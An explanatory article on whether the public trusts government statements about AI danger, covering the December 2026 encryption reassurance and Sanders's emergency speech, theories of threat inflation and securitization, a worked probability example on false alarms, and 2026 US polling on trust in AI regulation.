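# Public trust in what governments say about AI safety, and politicians' use of AI threats to justify action

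## What governments claim about AI danger, and what it means to trust them

Governments make public statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to calm people about a risk or to win their support for acting on it. Political scientists, pollsters and risk scholars have studied whether people believe such statements, whether politicians exaggerate danger to get their policies through, and how such exaggeration affects later policy.

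On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They were the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency". Only the president can formally declare one, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, so the speech changed no law. Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities.

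The agencies and Sanders asked the public for different kinds of belief. The agencies asked people to take their word for a present fact. They know which systems the discoveries affect and how badly, but the public does not, because the NSA named neither the systems nor the nature of the discoveries, according to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Sanders asked people to agree that a possible future is bad enough to act on now. He gave his reasons openly, and most came from other people. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quoted him as saying that he is "not an expert", that the fears might be misplaced, and that he would "rather be safe than sorry". A listener could think every forecast he cited unlikely and still support his bill because the stakes are so high, or accept the forecasts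 and oppose the bill because they think a ban would not work.

Governments often reassure and warn at the same time. On the day the joint statement said there was no immediate threat, the NSA also urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The two messages can be consistent, although Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, took the NSA's advice as a sign that the agencies disagreed. Adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that is not urgent for a shop's website may be urgent for secrets that must be kept for decades. But the agencies did not explain this to the general public.

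### Terms

The agencies' sentence was an official reassurance, a statement by a government or office-holder that an AI risk is small, remote or under control. It is like a mayor telling residents after a flood that the tap water is safe. Sanders made a threat claim, a statement by a government or politician that AI, or a rival's AI, poses a danger that calls for action. This is like the mayor telling residents to boil their water.

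His largest fear was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The systems in dispute are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose that label without changing, because newer models overtake it.

Hype is a claim, hopeful or fearful, about what AI can or will do that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. An advertisement claiming that a pill melts fat overnight is hype, and so is a baseless rumor that the pill kills. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, likewise grouped predictions of human extinction with promises to cure cancer. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, set a stricter standard, which few political speeches would meet. She counted as hype any claim about AI's performance or capabilities not backed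 by rigorous theory or by reproducible research that holds up outside the original experiment.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. Frightening language alone does not prove threat inflation. Common Dreams reported that in an August 2026 letter to AI executives, Sanders quoted the head of the CIA as calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Whether that comparison inflates the threat depends on how the CIA head thought the two were alike and what he knew.

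A race argument is the claim that a rival, usually China, will gain a dangerous lead in AI unless the country adopts a given policy. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). He was playing down the need for controls, but the same premise can equally support export bans or tighter security at AI companies.

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. For example, a town might accept a night curfew once its council describes a run of burglaries as a siege. Sanders's speech fits this definition only in part, because he spoke of survival but asked for a bill that Congress would debate and vote on. Certainty about the future can also narrow debate without talk of emergency. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating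 certainty where there is none*, found that influential technology commentators make assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention.

A false alarm is a warning about a danger that does not appear, unless the warning prevented it. A smoke detector gives a false alarm when burnt toast sets it off, but not when it wakes a family in time to put out a fire before it damages the house. A framing experiment randomly assigns people to read different accounts of an issue, then compares their opinions. For example, researchers might describe the same minced beef to some shoppers as 80% lean and to others as 20% fat, then ask everyone how healthy it is.

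### Four things people call trust

Trust is the public's belief that a source is honest and competent, whereas trustworthiness is whether the source actually is. For example, a garage can overcharge loyal customers for years while an honest one nearby has none.

Commentators and pollsters also use "trust" for several different attitudes, and a person can hold one without the others. People may think a government is honest, meaning that its officials say what they believe, or competent, meaning that those beliefs are well founded. They may expect it to act on a danger it recognizes. They may also believe a particular statement regardless of what they think of the office that issued it.

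People can trust a government agency's competence without trusting its honesty, as encryption shows. Hardly anyone doubts the NSA's skill with codes, but the agency also gathers intelligence by reading other people's messages, which gives it a motive to keep quiet about a weakness. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wants the government to speak on the subject through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, rather than through the NSA. Trusting politicians to be honest is also different from trusting them to act. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and a voter who thinks he is sincere has good reason to expect little regulation. Someone who assumes that officials lie could still have believed one particular statement, the reassurance of 2 December,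 because outside experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Poll wording blurs these differences. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) collects several of the best-known results. In one 2025 survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with a global average of 54%. A respondent could take "responsibly" to mean honestly, skillfully or in the public interest. The Pew Research Center asked about regulating "effectively", which is closer to a question about competence. Across 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to do so and 53% trusted the European Union. In another poll, 41% of Americans said federal regulation would not go far enough and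 27% said it would go too far. Those answers depend on how willing people think the government is to act, but also on how much regulation they want. None of these polls asked whether a particular official statement was true, so the 31% figure doesn't show how many Americans believed the agencies about encryption.

### Judging whether a claim was overstated

It helps to judge a claim both by what the speaker could have known at the time (the evidence test) and by what happened afterwards (the outcome test). A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain based on good data passes the evidence test even if the day stays dry. Someone who predicts rain because his knee aches fails that test even if it rains.

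In 2024 Thais objected to claims that language models could reason in a general way, and to the widespread expectation that human-level AI would arrive soon. She had good reason to object, because models did well on some reasoning benchmarks but much worse than people on others, and researchers had shown that one earlier model passed a test of argument by using statistical cues in the questions. Anyone who predicted then that such models would soon worry professional cryptographers would have gone well beyond that evidence, but would have been right. By the end of November 2026, an Anthropic model had found a potential attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers.

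Accusations of hype can be put to the same two tests. Coyne wrote in January 2026 that AI was near "the peak of hype", where the gap between expected and actual abilities is widest. Her evidence for the timing was the level of excitement, investment and discussion, which measures expectations but is weak evidence of abilities. Within the year, the NSA had issued a warning about those abilities.

Official claims are harder to score than these. Outsiders cannot apply the evidence test to the encryption reassurance while the agencies withhold the evidence. The wording makes the outcome test hard to apply too, since a serious breach in one industry next year would be neither "immediate" nor "widespread". If operators upgrade quickly and nothing happens, that won't show whether the danger was slight or the warning worked.

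The outcome test is almost useless for claims about existential risk. If a warning of extinction proved correct, no one would be left to confirm it, and both a skeptic and someone who believes in a small yearly risk would expect humanity to survive another year. Arguments over such warnings therefore have to rest on the evidence test. Numerical claims are easier to check. In October 2025 Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million US jobs. Employment statistics will help test that figure, although smaller losses would not disprove a claim about what "could" happen. Explaining why officials might overstate or understate danger requires theory, and showing that they overstated it does not establish whether anyone meant to mislead.

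### Who can check

Some of the bodies best placed to check a government's claims about AI danger are part of that government. The US testing institute, part of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. An Associated Press report from November 2026, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the center as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

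Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later co-signed the encryption reassurance. Staff he co-managed would find it awkward to contradict him in public. Some people argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Perhaps it would, but it would not by itself give the public test results to read, as US car-safety regulators do by publishing their crash-test data.

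Outside evaluators include academics, nonprofit testing groups such as METR, and panels of specialists. Anthropic showed its lattice results to outside cryptographers before publishing them. Such checks depend on access, and the agencies released no comparable material about the discoveries behind their statement.

Legislatures can call witnesses and demand documents. In August 2026 members of Congress asked why CAISSI's reports had stopped appearing, and after the technology outages of November some lawmakers pressed Trump to revive the Biden-era Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate. Legislative oversight depends heavily on who holds the majority. Republicans kept the House Intelligence Committee out of closed-door interviews with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Courts can make officials justify a measure, but only after someone sues, and judges often defer to the government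 on national security. Reporters can work faster than either, but they need sources who will talk. Soghoian complained that the experts who could explain the encryption problem were staying quiet, and NIST (2026) published a statement only on 3 December, a day after the other agencies.

Most people cannot check official claims about AI danger themselves, so they have to judge whoever is making them. Thais observed that when AI developers exaggerate, the work of checking falls to consumers, regulators and outside researchers, who often lack the skill or the access. Official claims put citizens in the same position, and daily life gives them few clues. People may notice when tap water tastes wrong, but weak encryption looks the same as strong encryption until someone breaks it.

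### How official tone changed, 2023 to 2026

The US government sounded concerned about AI in 2023 but emphasized opportunity in 2025. In 2026, its security agencies warned of AI's dangers while the president mostly played them down.

- 4 May 2023: The White House called in technology chief executives to discuss the technology's risks, according to AFP's *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023).
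- November 2023: Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety.
- January 2025: Trump returned to office and revoked President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI.
- February 2025: Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety.
- February 2025: Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US institute also lost "safety" from its name and became CAISI.
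- June 2026: The US government cited a security threat in an order against Anthropic's models.
- 22 June 2026: The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint "call to action" on AI, which NSA (2026) published.
- 3 September 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.
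- 8 September 2026: NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that Chinese companies were using US frontier models' outputs to train their own on an industrial scale.
- 14 September 2026: Vance said the administration was "concerned" about AI but wanted to regulate "smartly".
- September 2026: Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.
- 25 September 2026: Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.
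- November 2026: Trump said the month's technology outages did not worry him.
- 2 December 2026: Three US agencies played down the immediate threat to encryption, and Sanders called AI a national emergency.

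## Why officials may exaggerate or play down a danger: the theory

Officials often know more than the public about a danger, and they stand to gain or lose by what the public believes about it. Scholars of war, security and risk have built several theories on those two facts. Most were developed for other subjects, mainly the Iraq war, nuclear power and the internet. They give reasons to expect exaggeration or false reassurance about AI, but they can't show that a particular official has offered either.

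### Threat inflation

Many political scientists expect voters in democracies to recognize exaggerated threats. Voters pay for wars, so they have good reason to examine the case for one, and the press, opposition parties and independent experts help them do it. Scholars call this open debate a marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked why it had not stopped the US government's exaggerated case for invading Iraq.

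Part of his answer was that the shock of the attacks of 11 September 2001 made people less skeptical. The rest was how the US government ordinarily works. The White House controls secret intelligence, so it can publish the findings that help its case and keep the caveats classified. A president also carries more authority on national security than any critic, even one with better evidence. The institutions that should challenge the government's claims are weak because opposition politicians fear looking soft, reporters lack prominent opponents to quote, and experts contradict one another in public.

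Officials can also win a majority by changing what the argument is about, without changing anyone's mind on the original question. Suppose 60 of 100 voters oppose a public subsidy for data centers because it costs too much. Its supporters stop arguing about cost and warn that China will take the lead in AI without it. If 20 of the 60 opponents come to care more about China than about cost, the subsidy wins by 60 to 40, even though all 60 still think it costs too much. Kaufmann illustrated the tactic with US politics before the Civil War. The party of commerce and industry, under its successive names, won only two of the fifteen presidential elections from 1800 to 1856. It gained power when slavery replaced economic policy as the main issue and split its opponents. The tactic works best on subjects that are new to most voters, because few of them have settled views.

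On this account, officials should find it easier to inflate a threat in national security than in domestic policy, where courts, unions and legislators also speak with authority. They should find it easiest when the evidence is secret. Claims about Chinese AI and weak encryption concern national security and rely on secret evidence. Job losses are a domestic issue, and public statistics can test claims about them. Governments control the evidence about AI less completely than the White House controlled prewar intelligence, because AI companies run many of the tests on their own models.

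Kaufmann listed four signs of threat inflation that don't depend on hindsight:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case assertions across a range of unrelated factual questions
- a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for comforting evidence
- circular reasoning

The plausibility test is hard to apply to extinction from AI, because almost every view has the support of some serious researcher. Circular reasoning is easier to spot, and it makes an argument fail whatever experts think. For example, an official might infer from a rival's secrecy that the rival has a dangerous model, then cite that model as evidence that the secrecy is sinister.

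Scholars disagree about where the exaggeration starts, and *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) groups their explanations accordingly. Realists trace it to uncertainty about rivals' intentions, which leads governments to plan for the worst, so a claim that looks inflated afterwards may have been reasonable at the time. Psychologists argue that officials, like other people, fit ambiguous facts to what they already expect, and attribute a rival's arms purchases to its hostile character but their own to circumstances. Scholars of domestic politics point to elections, budgets and rivalry between agencies. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, argue that a nation's identity affects which threats seem obvious and which go unnoticed.

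Each of these explanations would produce different evidence. If uncertainty is the cause, officials should exaggerate less when they have better intelligence. If elections and budgets are the cause, their claims should grow more alarming before votes and spending decisions. If officials are deceiving themselves, they should make the same inflated claims in private as in public. Private records would help most in telling these explanations apart, but governments usually keep them closed for years.

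Material interests may also determine which threats are exaggerated. A chapter on US foreign policy from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that expansive policies concentrate benefits on a few groups, which then promote themselves by exaggerating threats. The costs are spread across everyone else, so few people organize against the policies. If so, the dangers exaggerated should mainly be those whose remedy benefits a particular group. But leaders may exaggerate without such an interest. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, described a long tradition of overstatement by governments preparing the public for sacrifice.

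Some analysts dispute that officials lead and a frightened public follows. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both executive power and public fear as explanations of the Iraq war, and argues that a majority opposed to the war was silenced and then defeated. A Cato Institute analysis of counterterrorism argues that officials respond to public fear more than they create it. If AI follows that pattern, officials will give alarming speeches after polls show that the public is worried. Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics*, points out that some attempts to frighten the public fail.

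### Securitization and the audience's consent

The audience's power to refuse is central to securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a minister or other speaker with authority declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive, such as a state, an economy or even a local species, is in immediate mortal danger, then asks for emergency measures. If the relevant audience refuses, the speech remains what the theory calls a securitizing move, an attempt that failed.

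The audience whose agreement counts may be legislators, generals or business leaders rather than the whole public. A measure can therefore go through without majority support in the polls, and widespread public alarm can lead to no action. A researcher who reads only speeches can find attempts at securitization but can't tell which succeeded. This limits text studies such as *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025).

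Securitization differs from threat inflation because it does not require exaggeration. A government could securitize an asteroid on course for Earth while describing it accurately, or inflate a threat merely to win an ordinary budget vote. Securitization theory is about how people come to treat a danger as an emergency, whether or not the danger is real. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorists do but have never justified suspending civil rights. The number of deaths therefore does not determine which dangers lead to emergency powers. The fear of terrorism may still be well founded, since a danger that could suddenly grow may deserve more attention than its past death toll suggests.

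Buzan and his colleagues were wary of treating even real problems as security emergencies, because emergency powers fall outside legal control and one state's defensive steps can frighten another into arming. Critics reply that some problems, such as climate change, are serious enough to need emergency action.

Scholars also disagree about how unusual measures must be to count as securitization. The original theory requires governments to break free of ordinary rules, but scholars have objected that liberal democracies do not always respond to a securitized threat with exceptional policies, as Floyd notes in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*. The definition matters for AI because a government can restrict chip exports or refuse to buy a company's model under existing laws. A strict definition would exclude such steps, even if officials made dramatic speeches about them.

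Elsewhere Floyd argues that people who securitize an issue mostly believe the threat is real. Asking them to think harder about the word "security" is therefore unlikely to change their minds, so critics need evidence that the belief is wrong.

### Technopanics

Another account starts with new technologies rather than foreign enemies. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) describes a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially when young people use it. Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that technopanics rest on a simple appeal to fear, in which a technology should not be allowed because something frightening will happen if it is.

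Many people can keep a panic going without any of them lying. In the case of violent video games, some researchers staked their reputations on finding harm, and funders had more reason to pay for research on a problem than on a non-problem. News outlets reported the most negative results because anxious readers wanted them, and politicians took the chance to look concerned. Thierer called this a fear cycle. He also cited a finding from psychology that people tend to think media influence others more than themselves, so someone who feels immune to violent games may still want to ban them to protect everyone else.

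If he is right, alarm should depend more on how unfamiliar a technology is than on measured harm, and should fade as people get used to the technology. He also expected repeated panics to do lasting damage, because people would stop believing governments, campaigners and the press, and trivial fears would distract them from serious ones.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied the idea to AI. The signs of panic they listed include apocalyptic language, repeated references to films like *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls. They argued that talk of existential risk draws attention away from other risks and pushes lawmakers toward rules that would block useful inventions. But they acknowledged that AI systems can pose real threats and that calling a reaction a technopanic does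 not make the technology harmless.

That concession makes the label not very useful. An appeal to fear can be sound. "That bottle contains poison, so don't drink from it" has the same form as the argument against video games, and it is a good argument if the bottle does contain poison. Thierer asked good questions about games, such as whether other causes could explain the violence and whether parents could solve the problem without a ban. Those questions are a better test of a warning than most of the signs of panic, which concern only its tone.

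The historical record that supports the theory is also selective. Comic books and rock music appear in histories of panic because they turned out to be mostly harmless. A list of every early warning about a new product would include leaded gasoline and asbestos. Thierer's own example of a typical fear appeal, which started from the premise that cyberattacks would grow more sophisticated until one was catastrophic, has partly come true. Attacks have grown more sophisticated, although that does not show that one will be catastrophic or justify the sweeping regulation he opposed.

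### Reasons to reassure

Officials also have reasons to play a danger down, such as the fear of causing panic. A banking regulator who announces that a bank may fail can cause it to fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. The regulator therefore has a reason to appear calm even when the bank is in trouble. Officials who learn of a flaw in widely used software face a similar choice, since an early warning may tell attackers where to look before a fix is ready. The motive can be honorable, but people who understand it know that officials would have reassured them whether or not the danger was serious.

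Officials may also have a financial reason to play down a danger. A seaside town loses visitors if its council announces that the water is polluted. Similarly, a government that counts on AI for growth, tax revenue or military strength stands to lose some of those benefits by calling AI dangerous, and the potential loss grows with the country's investment.

The wish to avoid blame can lead officials either to exaggerate a danger or to play it down. An intelligence chief who misses an attack may lose the job, while few voters remember a needless warning, so staying silent is riskier than warning. But a minister who approved a product, or argued against regulating it, would admit a mistake by later calling it dangerous, and would have more to retract after each new assurance. If officials want to avoid blame, we would therefore expect them to raise alarm about dangers that come from outsiders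 and to offer reassurance about dangers they approved or promoted themselves.

These incentives could lead a government to call a rival's AI a grave danger and its own industry's AI safe, because warnings about the rival attract support and money, while warnings about domestic models invite demands for regulation. The contrast alone would not prove a political motive, since the rival's models might be more dangerous, or the rival might be more willing to misuse them. A critic alleging bias would have to show that officials treated similar evidence differently depending on whose model it concerned.

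### Losing and gaining trust

How much officials risk by making a bad claim depends on how people revise their trust. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that destroy trust, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. His research on nuclear energy found that bad events lowered reported trust much more than good events raised it. He used the term "asymmetry principle" for the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create. This is partly because an accident is a distinct event that reporters can cover, unlike a year of safe operation.

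Later studies supported the finding but suggested that people's existing attitudes also matter. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. They then considered the role of prior beliefs. Someone who already dislikes modified food may find bad news about it more convincing, which could produce this difference even if bad news is not inherently more influential. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad, and strong trust could survive bad news.

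All these studies relied on questionnaires. People who say that an accident would destroy their trust may forgive the operator when one happens, or may have had little trust to lose. Given the findings, it is reasonable to expect officials to lose more trust from a false alarm than they gain from a correct one, but the findings don't show how much they would lose.

### A worked example

Exaggeration can weaken later warnings even when listeners are perfectly rational, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, so the chance of danger before anyone speaks is 10%. A careful official raises the alarm in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, because there are nine times as many safe cases. Someone who hears an alarm should put the chance of danger at 90 ÷ 180, or 50%.

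An alarmist official catches the same 90 real dangers but also raises the alarm in half of the safe cases, producing 450 false alarms. The chance of danger after an alarm is now 90 ÷ 540, or about 17%.

| What listeners know about the official | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Alarmist | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| Equally likely to be either | 90 | 270 | 25% |
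| The same, after one false alarm | 90 | 390 | 19% |

Listeners rarely know which type of official they are hearing. If they think each type is equally likely, they expect false alarms in 30% of safe cases, halfway between 10% and 50%. That makes 270 false alarms and 90 true ones, so the chance of danger after a warning is 90 ÷ 360, or 25%.

Now suppose listeners learn that an alarm was false. Alarmists raise the alarm in safe cases five times as often as careful officials do, so the odds that this official is an alarmist rise from even to five to one. Listeners now see a one-in-six chance that the official is careful, so they expect false alarms in (1/6 × 10%) + (5/6 × 50%) of safe cases, which is about 43%, or 390 out of 900. After the next alarm, they put the chance of danger at 90 ÷ (90 + 390), or about 19%.

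A second false alarm would lower the figure only to about 17%, so the first causes most of the loss of trust. A correct alarm restores none of it, because careful officials and alarmists both warn of 90% of real dangers. Staying quiet about something that proves safe does restore some trust. Careful officials stay quiet in 90% of safe cases and alarmists in 50%, so each such silence multiplies the odds that an official is careful by 1.8. It takes three silences to outweigh one false alarm, and the public may not notice any of them. The model produces an asymmetry like Slovic's without assuming that people overreact to bad news. This result depends on both types warning of real dangers equally often. If careful officials did so more often, correct alarms would restore some trust.

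The same method applies to reassurance. Suppose an official says "there is no danger" in 95% of dangerous cases and 95% of safe ones. That makes 95 false reassurances and 855 true ones, so the chance of danger after hearing one is 95 ÷ 950, or 10%. Listeners started with the same 10%, so they have learned nothing. When the careful official raises no alarm, the chance of danger falls to 10 ÷ 820, or about 1%, because that official usually warns people when there is a danger.

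It can be reasonable to act on a warning that is probably false. A 17% chance of danger justifies a precaution that would remove the danger and costs less than about a sixth of the harm it would prevent. Sanders's "rather be safe than sorry" relies on this kind of reasoning.

### Warnings that prevent harm, and listeners who take sides

The calculation assumes that listeners eventually learn whether a danger was real, but usually they see only whether harm followed. Suppose people act on the careful official's 90 correct alarms and prevent the harm in 60 cases. The public then sees harm after only 30 of 180 alarms, or 17%. If nobody acts on the alarmist's warnings, harm also follows 17% of them, so the two officials look equally reliable to the public even though the alarmist raised 450 false alarms.

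Inspectors can sometimes tell a danger that was prevented from one that never existed by looking for evidence that does not depend on the outcome. If engineers close a bridge and find deep cracks, the bridge was dangerous even though it never fell. Inspectors can also compare places that acted on a warning with places that ignored it. With AI, testers could show that a model did something dangerous before a repair and stopped doing it afterwards. A ban on building a model leaves less to examine, because nobody finds out what the model would have done. Officials whose warning was wrong can exploit this uncertainty by claiming that it saved everyone, so that claim needs evidence as much as the original warning did.

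Party loyalty causes a different problem because listeners start with different opinions of the speaker. Suppose supporters think there is a 90% chance that the official is careful, while opponents think there is a 10% chance. After the same alarm, supporters put the chance of danger at 42% and opponents at 18%. If everyone agrees that the alarm was false, then after the next alarm supporters will put the chance of danger at 29% and opponents at 17%. Nearly all of the drop is among supporters, because opponents had little trust in the official to begin with.

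But supporters may not agree that the alarm was false. Kaufmann found that a year after the invasion of Iraq, Americans' belief in the government's prewar claims had declined only slightly, despite fruitless searches for weapons. Psychological theories of threat inflation would predict this, because people interpret new facts using what they already believe. Where loyalty is that strong, a false alarm may do little harm to an official's standing with either supporters or opponents, and the most harm among people with no firm allegiance.

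## What surveys show about public trust in government on AI

Surveys in 2026 found that Americans had little trust in their government on AI, which affects how much trust an official could lose through a false alarm. Throughout the year, most doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, and by autumn most disapproved of the president's handling of it. Most also wanted the government to do more.

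### How Americans rate their government on AI

In February 2026, 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", up from 62% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The question is mainly about competence, though someone who thinks officials could regulate AI well but won't try also has good reason to give this answer.

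*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a similar majority on whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. Of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March, 65% said it had done "too little", 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". The share saying "too little" was highest, at 83%, among people who expected AI to be very bad for the country. It was 43% among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, but that figure is rough because the group contained only about 90 people.

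In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or not seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported these figures in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) and added that a third of Republicans shared the criticism of the administration. In the same poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, International Business Times reported in *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Fewer saw foreign competition (74%) or illegal immigration (60%) as a threat to workers.

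In three autumn polls, between 19% and 31% of respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September and found 31% approval (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and 67% disapproval (Associated Press, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). *Trump and AI*, a results sheet that names no sponsor, reports 19% approval among 1,007 likely voters in mid-September. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in November found 26% approval among registered voters, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

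| Source | Whom the pollsters asked | Approve | Disapprove | Approval among those who gave a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | Likely voters, 15–16 September | 19% | 52% | 27% |
| Labow and the Associated Press | Adults, 24–28 September | 31% | 67% | 32% |
| EconoTimes | Registered voters, November | 26% | 56% | 32% |

Most of the disagreement between the polls comes from people without an opinion. In the likely-voter poll 29% chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people who gave one, the gap between those two polls shrinks from 12 points to 5. A politician could quote the 19% to show that Trump had lost the public on AI, or the 52% from the same poll to show that few people had turned against him.

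People who disapprove of Trump's approach to AI could think he regulates too much or too little, but the likely-voter poll suggests that most think he is doing too little. In that poll, 76% said they put safety first and 12% said innovation, while 55% said Trump put innovation first and 13% said safety. Forcing a choice between the two exaggerates the conflict, because many people presumably want both.

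### Trust changes with the party in power

In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, counting people who lean toward each party. When Pew asked again in 2026, under Trump, Democrats were the more doubtful party, at 74% compared with 61% of Republicans.

A likely explanation is that many people were judging the president rather than the agencies that would write and enforce the rules. But policy had also changed. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, which gave Democrats who liked that order a reason to lose confidence unrelated to party loyalty. Party loyalty also can't explain why six in ten Republicans doubted a government run by their own party.

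Opinions of AI companies also split along party lines. In both years, 59% of adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The companies had not changed hands, so perhaps people had come to associate the industry with the president.

This means that a large majority of one party starts out doubting an official's warning, and the last election determines which party.

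AI still divides the parties less than most issues do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight.

Polls can make the parties look more trusted than they are if they don't offer "neither" as an answer. In April 2026 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters which party would better handle AI, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In September AP-NORC also let people say that they trusted neither party. Labow reported that 39% did so, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The polls were five months apart and one covered only registered voters, but the extra answer probably explains most of the difference,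 because people who trust neither party can still pick the one they think would do less harm.

### Who should judge whether a model is safe

Most polls ask about the government alone. In June 2026, the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more, if they had to pick, to determine whether a model made by Anthropic was safe. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the government over a security order. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

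The people who chose a side favored the government by 68% to 32%, but they were a minority of respondents. If everyone else had been forced to choose, the government's share could have been anywhere between 30% and 86%. We can't assume that the undecided would have divided in the same way, because people who follow such disputes may differ from people who don't.

People can choose the government without trusting it much. A diner may think the health inspector is lazy but still trust the inspector more than the cook to say whether the kitchen is clean, because the inspector doesn't lose money if the restaurant closes. Anthropic almost certainly knew more about its own model than the government did, but it stood to make money from the model's release. The question doesn't separate skill from honesty, so we don't know which one people had in mind.

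Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. The government was chosen by 49%, the companies by 16%, and 35% were not sure. Across the two questions, at least 19% of the sample wanted the government to have the final say in general but did not name it as the better judge of Anthropic's model. Some of them hadn't heard of the dispute. For others, the two answers may be consistent, since citizens can vote out a government that decides badly but not a company.

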